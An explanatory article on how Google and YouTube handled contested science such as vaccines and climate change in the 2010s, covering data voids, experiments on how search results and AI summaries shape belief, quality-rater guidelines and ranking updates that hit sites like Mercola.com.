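# How search platforms handled contested science in the 2010s, and what AI assistants took over from them

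## What did people find when they searched for contested science, and why did platforms step in?

Contested science is science that people dispute in public, whether or not experts still dispute it. Examples include vaccine safety, the causes of global warming, diets and miracle cures. In the 2010s many people came across these disputes through online searches. One in 20 Google searches was about health, according to *A remedy for your health-related questions*, Google's 2015 announcement of a new health feature. YouTube, owned by the same parent company, was by then the second most popular search engine in many countries. In *Science and Environmental Communication on YouTube* (2019), Allgaier, a social scientist at RWTH Aachen University, cites a German survey in which nearly four in five people aged 14 to 29 used YouTube or similar sites specifically to learn about science.

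Early in the decade, the companies mostly treated a search about vaccines like a search about basketball, ranking whatever was on the web. Between 2015 and 2019, they began to intervene. They wrote their own answers, ranked some publishers higher and others lower, put reference text beside videos, and recommended certain videos less.

### Settled questions and open ones

Experts have settled some of these questions. Vaccines do not cause autism. The claim that they do spread from a paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield, and several later studies found no link. Human activity is the main cause of recent warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, calls humans the "dominant cause" of warming since the 1950s, and Allgaier cites a survey of the research literature that found 97% agreement.

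Other questions are open among experts too. Researchers disagree about climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset warming, including whether anyone should try it. A 2018 Lifehacker guide to health searches lists breastfeeding, formula and the introduction of solid food as matters of real debate. In July 2018, Danny Sullivan, who speaks for Google on search, acknowledged in posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2018) that health is difficult "when some issues have legitimate differences of opinions or multiple treatments."

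Search engines use the same tools to rank results on settled and open questions. Putting a health agency's page on vaccines and autism above a campaigner's does the reader no harm, but doing the same on an open question can present one side of a live argument as the answer. When YouTube introduced information panels in 2018, it at first limited them to "well-established historical and scientific topics". Ranking has no such limit, because every search needs an order of results.

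The same term can refer to both a settled question and an open one. "Geoengineering" is another name for climate engineering, but it is also often used by people who believe the "chemtrails" theory, which holds that aircraft secretly spray the population with chemicals. The chemtrails question is settled. In a survey that Allgaier describes, 76 of 77 atmospheric chemists and geochemists had encountered no evidence of a secret spraying programme.

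### The parts of a results page

A parent who began typing a question about vaccines into Google in 2018 would see a list of predicted phrases before finishing the sentence. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) explains that such autocomplete predictions come from earlier searches, and that the more often people have used a phrase, the more likely the engine is to offer it. Engineers can suppress predictions, and Microsoft's Bing had limited them for searches that began "Jews are".

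The results come next, and their order matters more than anything else on the page. The engine determines that order from statistical signals, including the words on each page, the links between pages, the searcher's location and what earlier users did with similar results. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led anyone to the second page. A search company can therefore hide a site from nearly everyone, without deleting anything, by moving it from the first page to the third.

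Google could also place an answer above the ordinary links. A featured snippet, introduced in 2014, is a passage that software copies from a web page and displays as a reply to the question. A knowledge panel is a box of facts from Google's own database, which from 2015 included medical facts checked by doctors. The two are easy to confuse on screen. Sullivan, then still a journalist covering the search industry, said of the snippets in NPR's *Seeking Online Medical Advice* (2017): "Google actually doesn't know what's true and what's not true." Google also suggested related questions, each with its own snippet, and these snippets could contradict each other. When NPR's reporter looked up colloidal silver, a supplement of silver particles in water that can turn the skin blue, she found a warning from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, and praise from a site called DrAxe.com.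 Advertisements appeared in separate places on the page and followed different rules.

YouTube also ranked search results, but it could adjust more on the page where a viewer watched a video. A column of recommended videos ran beside the player, with the first marked "Up Next". Below the player there might be an information panel with a few lines from Wikipedia or Encyclopædia Britannica. Uploaders could earn money from advertisements, which ran on some of the conspiracy videos that Allgaier watched. YouTube could also remove videos. According to Southern, a news writer at Search Engine Journal, the company's policy as of 2019 was to remove only those that broke its rules and to recommend less often those that came close to breaking them.

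### Data voids

Some search phrases match so few reliable pages that unreliable ones rise to the top. Michael Golebiewski, a manager at Bing, coined the term "data void" for such phrases.

The phrase "vitamin K shot" became the standard medical example. Babies are born with too little vitamin K, which blood needs to clot, and the American Academy of Pediatrics has recommended an injection at birth since 1961. In June 2018, following a viral story about a child who died after the parents refused the injection, Google employees noticed that a site opposed to it outranked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, and reported this to the search team. When a Lifehacker writer searched for the phrase a few weeks later, the results were split about evenly between medical advice and arguments against the shot, which would have led a reader new to the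 subject to conclude that doctors were divided.

Sullivan and Lifehacker's writer both objected to the word "void" here because the CDC's page existed. Sullivan said that people kept producing new and sometimes controversial material around it. The objection is a fair criticism of the metaphor but a less fair one of the concept, because Golebiewski and boyd's definition also includes phrases for which the available material is "deeply problematic".

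Deleting the bad pages would not have solved the problem. Golebiewski and boyd argue that new bad content soon fills the gap unless somebody supplies good content. Google also didn't want to fix individual phrases by hand. It handled billions of searches a day, 15% of them never seen before, and Sullivan said the team looked for fixes to whole classes of query. Search engines of that period were also built to return something. As boyd later wrote in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, they never told users that there was too little information.

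People were still arguing over the injection years after the search results of 2018. ProPublica reported in 2026 that hospitals were recording an alarming rise in babies who did not get it, and that doctors in Tennessee and Oregon had heard reluctant families cite a 2010 article by Joseph Mercola, an osteopathic physician who sells alternative treatments. Mercola reversed his position in April 2026. Search can be only partly to blame, since ProPublica also pointed to social media and to distrust of medicine after the COVID-19 pandemic.

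### What the searches returned

Allgaier's study of climate videos is the best-known record of YouTube before most of its changes. He searched for ten phrases at least three times each, using Tor, which hides a user's identity and location, so that YouTube could not tailor the results to him. For each phrase he kept the first 20 suitable videos, roughly one page of results. He ran eight of the searches in 2015, one in 2016 and the last in December 2018. He watched all 200 videos and compared their statements with the IPCC's position.

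Of the 200 videos, 89 supported the consensus, four staged a debate between scientists and deniers, 16 denied that humans are warming the planet, and 91 promoted conspiracy theories, chiefly about chemtrails. The last two groups add up to 107 videos against the science, and The Conversation reported the finding as evidence that most YouTube videos on climate change oppose the consensus. But the total depends heavily on the choice of search phrases.

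| Search phrase | Supports consensus | Staged debate | Denies human causes | Conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Climate change | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Climate science | 16 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Global warming | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Climate engineering | 9 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Climate hacking (control) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Climate manipulation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Geoengineering | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
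| Climate modification | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Chemtrails (control) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

Of the 80 videos found with the four general phrases, 68 supported mainstream science. Of the 120 found with the other six, 97 opposed it. Allgaier had included "chemtrails" and "climate hacking" as controls because opponents of mainstream science favour those terms. Without them, the majority changes from opposing the consensus to supporting it, by 82 videos to 75. The two sides had almost the same number of views, about 16.9 million each, but a single conspiracy video accounted for 5.3 million of the opposing total.

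The alarming result is narrower than the headline suggests. A user who had read about "geoengineering", the scientists' own word, in a newspaper and searched for it got 18 conspiracy videos out of 20. This was partly deliberate. GeoEngineering Watch, a leading chemtrails website, told its followers to say "geoengineering" and "climate engineering", since anyone who looked up "chemtrails" would run into the word "hoax". Gupta's *Climate misinformation may be thriving on YouTube* describes another tactic, "mirroring", in which followers upload the same video to many channels under different keywords. The campaigners faced little competition because climate engineering researchers had hardly any presence on YouTube.

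A YouTube spokesperson said the study no longer reflected the site because it dated from 2018 and YouTube had made hundreds of changes since. Most of the searches were run three years before 2018, so the reply does little to weaken the study as evidence of what people found before the changes. The "climate modification" search, however, dates from December 2018, five months after YouTube launched its panels, and 19 of its 20 videos promoted the conspiracy theory.

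*Misinformation on vaccination* (Donzelli, Palomba and colleagues, 2018) found a worse balance in videos about vaccines and autism. On 1 August 2017, the researchers searched YouTube for the Italian word for autism paired with four forms of the words for vaccine and vaccination. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant results, 560 videos remained. Of these, 392 (70%) presented vaccines as a possible cause of autism or other serious harm, 126 rejected the link, and 42 gave both views. Two uploaders, Radio Autismo and Autismo Vaccini, posted 110 of the videos.

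These figures describe the videos available, not what a parent would see on the first page of results. Half of the videos had 671 views or fewer, and the other half drew 98% of all views. Even so, the hostile videos had more views, shares and likes on average. Donzelli and colleagues warn that the keyword "autism" may have skewed the sample, because the anti-vaccination movement has long claimed a link between vaccines and autism. They also found that uploads rejecting the link rose from 13 in 2014 to 54 in the first seven months of 2017.

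YouTube's recommendations could lead viewers from a reliable search result to anti-vaccination videos. In February 2019, a reporter for BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Is Still Recommending Medical Misinformation, Despite Lawmakers’ Concerns* ran vaccine searches in fresh sessions with no viewing history. On the first day, a little over two-thirds of the searches returned a professional medical source as the top result. Four days later, the recommendations that followed the first video were against vaccination in all 16 searches, even when that video came from a hospital. In 25 more tests over the next two days, YouTube mostly recommended a celebrity doctor and a popular debate show instead. Because the results varied so much, no single test can show what viewers in general saw. Renée DiResta, a propaganda researcher whom BuzzFeed News interviewed, described an "asymmetry of passion" in which parents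 who believe that a vaccine hurt their child make emotional videos about it, while no comparable number of parents make videos about uneventful vaccinations.

### The pressures, and the steps from 2015 to 2019

Disease outbreaks put pressure on the companies to act. When Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, broke out in New York City in August 2015, searches for it rose by more than 1,000%, and Google quickly added the disease to its health panels. During a measles outbreak concentrated in the Pacific Northwest in early 2019, Congressman Adam Schiff wrote to Google and Facebook about anti-vaccination material, and a House committee prepared a hearing.

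Journalists reported many of the cases. YouTube announced its change to recommendations after a BuzzFeed News report, and Sullivan posted about vitamin K in response to an article in Wired. It is hard to say how much each pressure mattered, since they tended to come at the same time. In boyd's view, the critics behind these pressures demanded better algorithms from the companies but lost interest in the people who were gaming those algorithms.

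The main steps were these:

- February 2015: Google introduces its health panels, which cover more than 400 conditions at launch according to The Next Web (2015).
- September 2015: Google (2015) announces a broader set of updates to the panels.
- 2017: YouTube adjusts its algorithms to promote sources it considers authoritative, as Firstpost's *YouTube to display information cues from Wikipedia articles alongside videos* (2018) recounts.
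- March 2018: YouTube, under criticism from lawmakers and media advocacy groups, announces "information cues" for videos.
- 9 July 2018: YouTube (2018) launches them as information panels.
- August 2018: the panels reach climate videos, as Glaser (2018), in *YouTube Is Adding Fact-Check Links for Videos*, reports.
- Early 2019: YouTube says it will recommend borderline videos less, meaning those that come close to breaking its rules.
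- February 2019: Google (2019) publishes a white paper on its work against disinformation in Search, News, YouTube and advertising.
- June 2019: Google begins a broad change to its rankings, and Mercola complains of losing about 99% of his Google traffic, in a passage that Respectful Insolence's *Has Google finally adjusted its algorithm to deprioritize quack content* (2019) quotes.

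## How much can a page of search results change what people believe?

When search companies moved health agencies up the page and campaigners down, they assumed that search results change what readers believe. That assumption could have been wrong, because someone who looks up vaccine safety may already have a firm opinion, or may skim three headlines and forget them. Researchers have tested it by showing different people different results on the same subject and then asking them all the same questions.

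### Vaccine results with and without the opponents

Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto (2014), in *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs*, used a Google tool that restricts the search engine to a chosen list of websites. They made one list of health agencies, such as the CDC and the World Health Organization (WHO), and sites with a recognised quality certificate, and another of 88 sites opposed to vaccination. Participants spent ten minutes reading about vaccination, using any queries they liked, and did not know the engine had been altered.

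In a pilot with 39 American students, only those who searched the reliable list did better afterwards on 14 true-or-false questions. Answers to four of 15 attitude questions also shifted, two in favour of vaccination among students with the reliable list and two against it among students with the hostile list. But the pilot proves little, because the groups had 12 to 14 people each and chance alone would produce about two such shifts across 45 comparisons.

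The main experiment had 197 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Five groups saw pages of ten results, of which 0, 4, 6, 8 or 10 came from opponents of vaccination, and a sixth group used ordinary Google. People who saw no anti-vaccination results knew more than the Google users and feared side effects less than every other group. These effects were medium-sized (*r* between 0.32 and 0.42). None of the other four groups differed reliably from the Google users on either measure. Fear rose with the share of anti-vaccination results, but the difference between the groups that saw none and four was as large as the difference between those that saw none and ten.

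Allam and colleagues conclude that attitudes improve only when the opposing view is absent. Their design doesn't fully support that, because the software put the opposing results at the top of the mixed pages, so a participant with four opposing results out of ten saw those four first. No participant saw a page with the opposing results at the bottom, which is closer to what Google later did.

The participants were poor at spotting bad pages. They gave a "like" in 83% of their ratings of reliable pages and 65% of their ratings of hostile ones.

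Two of the same researchers later kept the search results the same and varied the box beside them. In *Manipulating Google's Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing*, Ludolph, Allam and Schulz (2016) showed about 280 people result pages split evenly for and against vaccination. Some also saw a knowledge panel with a plain definition of vaccination from the WHO, some saw a harder one from Wikipedia, and some saw neither. People who read the plain definition knew more and feared side effects less than those who read the harder one. This is better evidence for plain wording than for panels. Half the participants also saw a warning that false information was in circulation. The warning seemed to help people who saw the plain definition and to have the opposite effect on everyone else, though this pattern could be due to chance.

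### Treatments that work and treatments that don't

In 2016 a 21-year-old Chinese student, Wei Zexi, died of a rare cancer after his family spent 200,000 yuan on an unproven treatment he had found through the search engine Baidu. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) open *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* with his case, then measure how often bad search results lead to bad medical judgements.

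The researchers asked 60 students at the University of Waterloo about ten treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag and cinnamon for diabetes. For each treatment, the students chose between "helps", "does not help" and "inconclusive". The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence on a treatment. Five of the treatments worked and five did not. Each student judged two treatments without any help and the other eight after being shown a page of ten search results. On each page, either eight results were correct and two were wrong, or two were correct and eight were wrong. The researchers also varied whether the first correct result appeared first or third on the page. They called a decision harmful if it was the opposite of the correct answer.

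| What the student saw | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong results, first correct one in third place | 23% | 41% |
| Mostly wrong results, correct one at the top | 23% | 35% |
| No results | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly correct results, first correct one in third place | 59% | 13% |
| Mostly correct results, correct one at the top | 70% | 6% |

Overall, correct results raised accuracy from 43% to 65%, and wrong ones cut it to 23%. Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, so students shown mostly wrong results did worse than chance, even though two of their ten results were right. The order of the results mattered less than the mix of right and wrong ones, and its effect was not statistically significant. The researchers varied order and mix separately, which helps answer the question Allam's design left open.

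Mostly wrong results did the most harm when the treatment didn't work. Half of the 12 students who judged cinnamon without search results correctly said that it does not help diabetes, compared with none of the 24 who saw mostly wrong results. These groups are small, but students leaned towards "helps" throughout, and search results lean the same way. Pogacar and colleagues cite an earlier audit of a major search engine in which about 81% of first-page results described the treatment as helpful and 7% said it didn't help. For a treatment that doesn't work, the "mostly wrong" page was therefore roughly what a real search engine returned.

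Knowing about a treatment gave students some protection. When most of the search results were wrong, students who knew the treatment well answered correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But even the students who knew it well did no better than students who had seen no results.

Earlier experimenters who asked for people's opinions before the search found those opinions hard to shift. Pogacar and colleagues chose not to ask, because participants who had stated a view would have to admit to the experimenter that they were wrong if they changed it. Their figures therefore compare groups and don't show how many individuals changed their minds.

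### Looking up a false story

Allam and Pogacar built their bad pages themselves. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments to test whether ordinary people typing their own words into a real search engine would end up on similar pages. People are commonly advised to check doubtful claims this way, and the US Surgeon General's office recommended it for health claims in 2021, according to Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*.

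On each day of the main experiments, the researchers took the most popular recent articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and had professional fact-checkers rate them. Participants read the articles and judged the central claim true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. In two experiments, only one of two groups searched for evidence before judging the articles. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often people called an article true.

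| Experiment | Comparison | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019–20) | Searchers and non-searchers, within two days of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 (2019–20) | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3 (2020) | As in 2, with the same articles 3 to 5 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 (2020) | As in 2, with COVID-19 articles only | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
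| 5 (2021) | Searchers and non-searchers, with Google results recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

About a third of readers who didn't search believed a false article, so an increase of six or seven percentage points means about a fifth more believers. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to "false".

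As the last column shows, searching also raised belief in true articles, and in the first and fifth experiments it did so by more than it raised belief in false ones. Part of the effect may be that searching makes people more likely to answer "true" in general. The pattern was similar in a smaller study of students, *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023). After a search, correct judgements of true news rose to about 88%, while correct judgements of false news fell from 96% to 80%.

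The fifth experiment shows where the bad information came from. A browser extension recorded participants' queries and the top ten Google results, and the researchers scored the results using ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists grade news sites for reliability. About 9% of queries were just the false article's headline or web address. Of those, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. When the researchers excluded the original article, the figures were 57% and 18%.

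One of the articles warned that COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates were leading the United States into an "engineered famine". Reliable outlets write about famine, but they don't call it engineered. No queries with the word "famine" alone returned unreliable sites, but 63% of those with "engineered famine" returned at least one. Searching for the phrase led people into a data void, much as searching for "geoengineering" did on YouTube.

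By these figures, pasted headlines account for only about a quarter of the queries that returned something unreliable, so they can't be the whole explanation. Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* and found that partial copying was also associated with error. People who ended up believing a false article had borrowed heavily from its headline and kept doing so from one query to the next. People who recognised it as false borrowed less and tried more queries, 1.8 on average against 1.5. This is only a correlation, and readers who already suspect an article may well search longer and in different words. The researchers also tried to teach better habits through prompts in the search interface, but these had little effect.

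A Google spokesperson told Scientific American that the company's ranking puts quality first and aims to keep harmful or misleading pages away from anyone who isn't looking for them. But when someone pastes in a false headline to check it, the search engine can't detect that purpose, and the wording of the query matches a search for pages that repeat the headline.

The rise in belief appeared among people whose results included a good share of unreliable sites, while belief didn't change among those who got only highly reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't causal, because people's own queries determined their results. If the relationship is causal, though, removing unreliable sites would keep searches from increasing false belief but wouldn't reduce it. Pogacar's correct results did better, perhaps because each one answered the exact question the student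 had to decide.

The data have weaknesses. Agreement among the fact-checkers was low, and the effect was smaller for articles that most of them agreed were false. When the researchers kept only articles whose rating did not depend on a single fact-checker, the effect was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. In the fifth experiment, 62% of the searching group dropped out, compared with 20% of the other group, although those who stayed looked similar in both groups. Few of the articles were about science in the narrow sense.

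### A leading query and a neutral one

People also steer their results when they have no article to copy from. Abualsaud and Smucker (2019) cite earlier work showing that people tend to include words like "help", "cure" or "treat" in questions about treatments, which favours pages that promise a benefit. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied this tendency in 21 experiments with 9,906 participants. In what they call the narrow search effect, people choose search terms that lean towards what they already think, the engine returns whatever best matches those terms, and people keep their old beliefs.

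Participants each ran one of three Google searches about caffeine, with roughly 90 people per search, and then rated caffeine from 1 (bad for health) to 7 (good for health).

| Search | Average rating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Caffeine's health benefits | 5.06 |
| Its benefits and its risks | 4.43 |
| Its health risks | 3.51 |

On a scale with a midpoint of 4, people who ran the neutral search rated caffeine as mildly good for them, while those who ran the "risks" search rated it as mildly bad. All three groups used the same engine and could have reached the same web pages. Since the researchers assigned the searches at random, prior opinion can't explain the difference. The wording of the query alone can't explain it either, because when another 251 people saw identical results under all three labels, their ratings did not differ.

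Few people deliberately slant their searches towards what they already believe. In a version of the study where participants picked a food or drink they were unsure about, only 8% said they had chosen their search term to confirm a belief. Their terms still leaned towards their beliefs, with a correlation of 0.34.

The effect also appeared with AI tools. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 to one of two opposed queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The answers acknowledged the other side, but people's opinions still moved in the direction of the query. On nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime, the two groups differed by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. With Google results, the gap had been much larger for nuclear energy, about the same for petrol prices and smaller for crime. Microsoft's AI version of Bing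 sometimes rewrote a leading query into a neutral one before searching, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but the caffeine effect appeared there as well.

An AI summary can also change opinions when it is only one item on a results page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults mock results pages about disputed health topics, such as raw milk and water fluoridation. Summaries that stressed either benefits or harms shifted attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with pages that had no summary. The shift was slightly larger when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle.

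### Broadening the results

People mostly didn't correct for their own narrow queries. Having them run a second search made no difference, but asking them beforehand to imagine what the opposite query would have returned roughly halved the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Changing the results was more effective. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that accepted any query about caffeine but, for some participants, alternated the results for that query with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". Those people rated caffeine at 4.72 afterwards, against 4.22 for people who saw only results for their own query. In another experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. One version was instructed to give the most relevant answer and the other to give a balanced one, both within about 250 words. The balanced version left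 people with a more favourable view of ageing minds (3.98 against 3.40). People did not find the broader material less useful or less relevant in either experiment, which removes one commercial objection to providing it.

Leung and Urminsky treat these shifts as an improvement, but they measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. Such shifts are a reasonable goal for caffeine, where the evidence points both ways, but would be a mistake for vaccines and autism. A page balanced between the two sides of that question would be nearly the same as the mixed page in Allam's experiment, which left readers as fearful as ordinary Google did. Leung and Urminsky themselves warn that where misinformation is common, broader results will show it to some people who would otherwise have missed it. The two experiments therefore support opposite policies, one for open questions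 and one for settled ones, and a search engine following both would first have to determine which kind of question it was handling.

### Forced searches, short follow-ups and weak opinions

In nearly all of these studies, researchers told participants to search and what to search about. Danaë Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected in Scientific American that people in the Aslett experiments might have behaved differently if they could have chosen whether to look something up. The instructions may also have affected the results, because they told participants who could find no trustworthy evidence to look for the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". Aslett and colleagues tried other wordings in a sixth experiment and got similar results. They also found that people in the comparison group who had searched without being prompted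 were more likely to believe false articles. But these people had chosen to search rather than being randomly assigned to do so, and they may have differed from the rest of the group in other ways.

The findings are mixed. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos, then searched for information about them and found the videos less credible afterwards. They visited fact-checking and government sites more often than anti-vaccination sites. Reliable pages about COVID-19 were plentiful by then, although the COVID-19 articles in Aslett's fourth experiment, in mid-2020, produced the usual harmful effect.

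People also hold their opinions loosely on most of these subjects. Leung and Urminsky chose caffeine partly for that reason, and expect smaller effects where people resist changing their minds. Even with caffeine, what people believed before a search was by far the best predictor of what they believed after it. Making everyone use the same neutral query weakened that link only modestly, from a coefficient of 0.64 to 0.55. A parent convinced that a vaccine injured their child would presumably change their beliefs much less.

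No one knows how long any of these changes last. Allam and colleagues, Pogacar and colleagues, Aslett and colleagues, and Leung and Urminsky all took their measurements in the same session as the search. Aslett's third experiment took place months after the articles appeared, but with new participants. The four studies came closest to observing real behaviour in a Dutch laboratory, where 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about the benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about the risks.

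## How did search engines decide which health and science pages to trust?

To treat settled questions differently from open ones, a search engine needs a way to identify expert opinion, which Google's software lacked. Algorithms alone can't verify whether a page is accurate, according to Southern's report on the company's 2019 white paper. So Google paid people to rate samples of search results by written rules, and used the ratings to decide which software changes were improvements.

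### From a rater's score to a new ranking

These people are the quality raters. Google has more than 10,000 of them around the world, working from guidelines of more than 170 pages.

Raters' scores affect rankings indirectly. To take an invented example of Google's procedure, suppose an engineer proposes that links from medical institutions should count for more in health searches. Google runs some searches through both the current and altered versions of the engine. A rater sees the two sets of results side by side, opens the pages and assesses them against the guidelines. If the altered version does better, Google has a reason to launch it. Once launched, the new formula ranks every page, including those no rater has opened. Google made more than 4,800 changes to Search in a single year.

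A rater who gives a page the lowest score does not lower its ranking. Google said so in *Updating Our Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015) and has repeated it with later editions. In March 2017, Google gave raters a flag for upsetting or offensive results. Search Engine Land reported that a flag had no immediate effect on the page and served as "training data" for the engineers who write the algorithms. Danny Sullivan said in 2018 that Google did not use the ratings for machine learning, according to *Is Google suppressing alternative health sites?*, an analysis by Marie Haynes Consulting, a firm that advises website owners.

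A sentence in the guidelines can matter far more than any single rating because it changes what counts as an improvement in later tests. Ben Gomes, Google's vice president of search, said the guidelines show what the company fundamentally wants its algorithms to do.

### The rules on health and science

In the May 2019 edition of its rater guidelines, Google (2019) asked raters mainly to judge the quality of the page, on a scale from Lowest to Highest, and how well the result met the searcher's needs. The edition is in the records of the US House of Representatives because Genius Media Group, known for its song lyrics site, attached it to a statement for an antitrust subcommittee.

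Google set the strictest quality standards for "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) pages, meaning those that could affect people's "future happiness, health, financial stability, or safety". The label covered medical advice and some science news. Raters looked for expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness (E-A-T), especially on these pages. Medical advice was supposed to come from people or organisations with medical expertise or accreditation, who reviewed and updated it regularly. Pages on scientific topics had to "represent well-established scientific consensus on issues where such consensus exists".

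The condition at the end of that sentence exempts open questions. For instance, raters had no consensus to enforce on whether anyone should try climate engineering. But Google gave raters little help in working out whether a consensus existed. If they were unsure, it told them to look for trustworthy sources and check.

Google's raters had to give the Lowest rating to debunked conspiracy theories and to "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) content that contradicted well-established expert consensus, regardless of the author's credentials. Google's examples included the claims that carrots cure cancer and that the moon landings were faked.

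For pages without such falsehoods, credentials mattered a great deal. One of Google's examples of a page rated Low explained how long the flu lasts, and the only fault Google listed was that nothing showed the author had medical expertise. Google rated more generously a forum where people described how long their relatives had lived with liver cancer, because they were sharing experience and not giving medical advice.

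Google wanted raters to stand in for ordinary users, so they judged a site's reputation by searching for its name, excluding its own pages, and reading news articles, reviews and Wikipedia for signs of awards or fraud. For the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, Google cited a Wikipedia article that mentioned the clinic's high place in a magazine's hospital rankings, and concluded, "Users can trust medical information on this website."

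An earlier edition of Google's rater guidelines, which Search Engine Watch quoted, asked that medical advice come from people with suitable expertise or accreditation. Appleton (2017), in *Updated Google Quality Rater Guidelines target fake news, low quality and clickbait*, reported that the March 2017 edition, which Google wrote after criticism over fake news in the 2016 US election, added a requirement to represent "scientific/medical consensus". Raters now had to check both who wrote a page and whether it agreed with the rest of the field.

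Google kept revising its guidelines. The section on reputation still covered only websites in the July 2017 edition (Google, 2017), but by May 2019 it also covered individual authors. In December 2022, Google added first-hand experience to the list of qualities, changing E-A-T to E-E-A-T (Google, 2022). It has since extended the guidelines to answers written by AI.

### What the software could measure

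A rater could check a page about kidney cleanses against the medical evidence, but the ranking software had to rely on indirect signs. The best known was PageRank, Google's original method, which treats links from other sites as evidence of importance. But popular sites of all kinds attract links. Science-Based Medicine, a blog by doctors and scientists critical of alternative medicine, complained that people who searched for health information found Mercola.com among pages from the CDC and the US National Institutes of Health.

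Google responded by giving more weight to signs of authority when its software detected that a query concerned a YMYL subject, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *SEO Tidbits From Google Fights Disinformation White Paper*. John Mueller, who advised website owners for Google, said in May 2019 that judging medical sites had once been "really hard" and that the algorithms had improved, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Implies It Got Better At Judging Quality Of Medical Sites* (2019).

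Haynes suspected that the software had gone further and was comparing a page's claims, perhaps identified from its title, with the information on trusted medical sites. One of her examples was a page selling a "kidney cleanse kit", which ranked first for "kidney cleanse" before August 2018, seventh or eighth before June 2019, and on the fourth page of results afterwards. Haynes acknowledged that this was more theory than fact, and Sullivan's public comments suggest that she was wrong. He said in September 2019 that machines can't tell whether content is accurate and can only check for signals of relevance and authority.

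If Sullivan was right, the raters and the software could disagree about the same page. A careful rater would give the Lowest rating to a page on a famous hospital's website that made a false claim, but the software would score the page on the hospital's reputation.

### The ranking changes of 2017 to 2019

Google made the first change, a small one, in spring 2017, when it altered its algorithms to favour more authoritative pages on queries that tended to return offensive or clearly misleading material. Paul Haahr, a senior search engineer, put these at about 0.1% of queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Algorithms Now Target Offensive, Upsetting, Inaccurate & Hateful Results* (2017).

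A much larger change began on 1 August 2018. Google called it a "broad core algorithm update" affecting every language and subject, while people in the industry called it the Medic update because so many health sites moved in the rankings. Search Engine Land's *Google's Aug. 1 core algorithm update* collected the evidence. Nearly half of the 325 sites reported as affected were in health, although their owners or consultants had volunteered them, so they weren't a random sample. Moz, which expresses daily movement in rankings as a temperature, recorded 124°F for health and more than 100°F for every other category. SEMrush, a competitor, gave health 9.4 on its own scale, the same as games and sports. The update clearly affected health sites, but it affected nearly every other kind of site too, and Google would not confirm any focus on medicine.

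Another broad update followed in June 2019. Haynes found large falls at several alternative health sites, including Mercola.com and Dr. Axe, and concluded that Google was suppressing sites that contradicted scientific consensus. But the update also hit publishers outside medicine. The Daily Mail, a British newspaper, reported losing half its search traffic, which seems to have returned after another update that September, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *DailyMail*. Haynes also listed Examine, a site that summarises research on food supplements, among the losers, which weakens the idea that the software was picking out bad science.

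*What Does It Mean to Have Good E-A-T* (2019), by the marketing agency Path Interactive, compared sites that had gained in search with sites that had lost. The health companies that gained were 28 years older on average than those that lost. Author biographies were common in both groups (86% of winners and 74% of losers), but the authors were real experts at 93% of winning sites and only 26% of losing ones. This pattern fits what Google told its raters to look for, but it doesn't prove that the software measured expertise, since older organisations are also likely to have more links, press coverage and doctors on staff.

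### Mercola.com

Joseph Mercola's site, whose vitamin K article worried families years later, is the best-documented case of a health site losing search visibility. Sistrix, a company that tracks search rankings, traces the decline in *From Dr. Mercola to Dr. Dolittle* to the last week of June 2017, when an unannounced Google update cut the site's visibility by 22%. Visibility kept falling for most of the next two years, apart from a brief recovery in March 2019, and the June 2019 update brought the total loss to 85% over 24 months.

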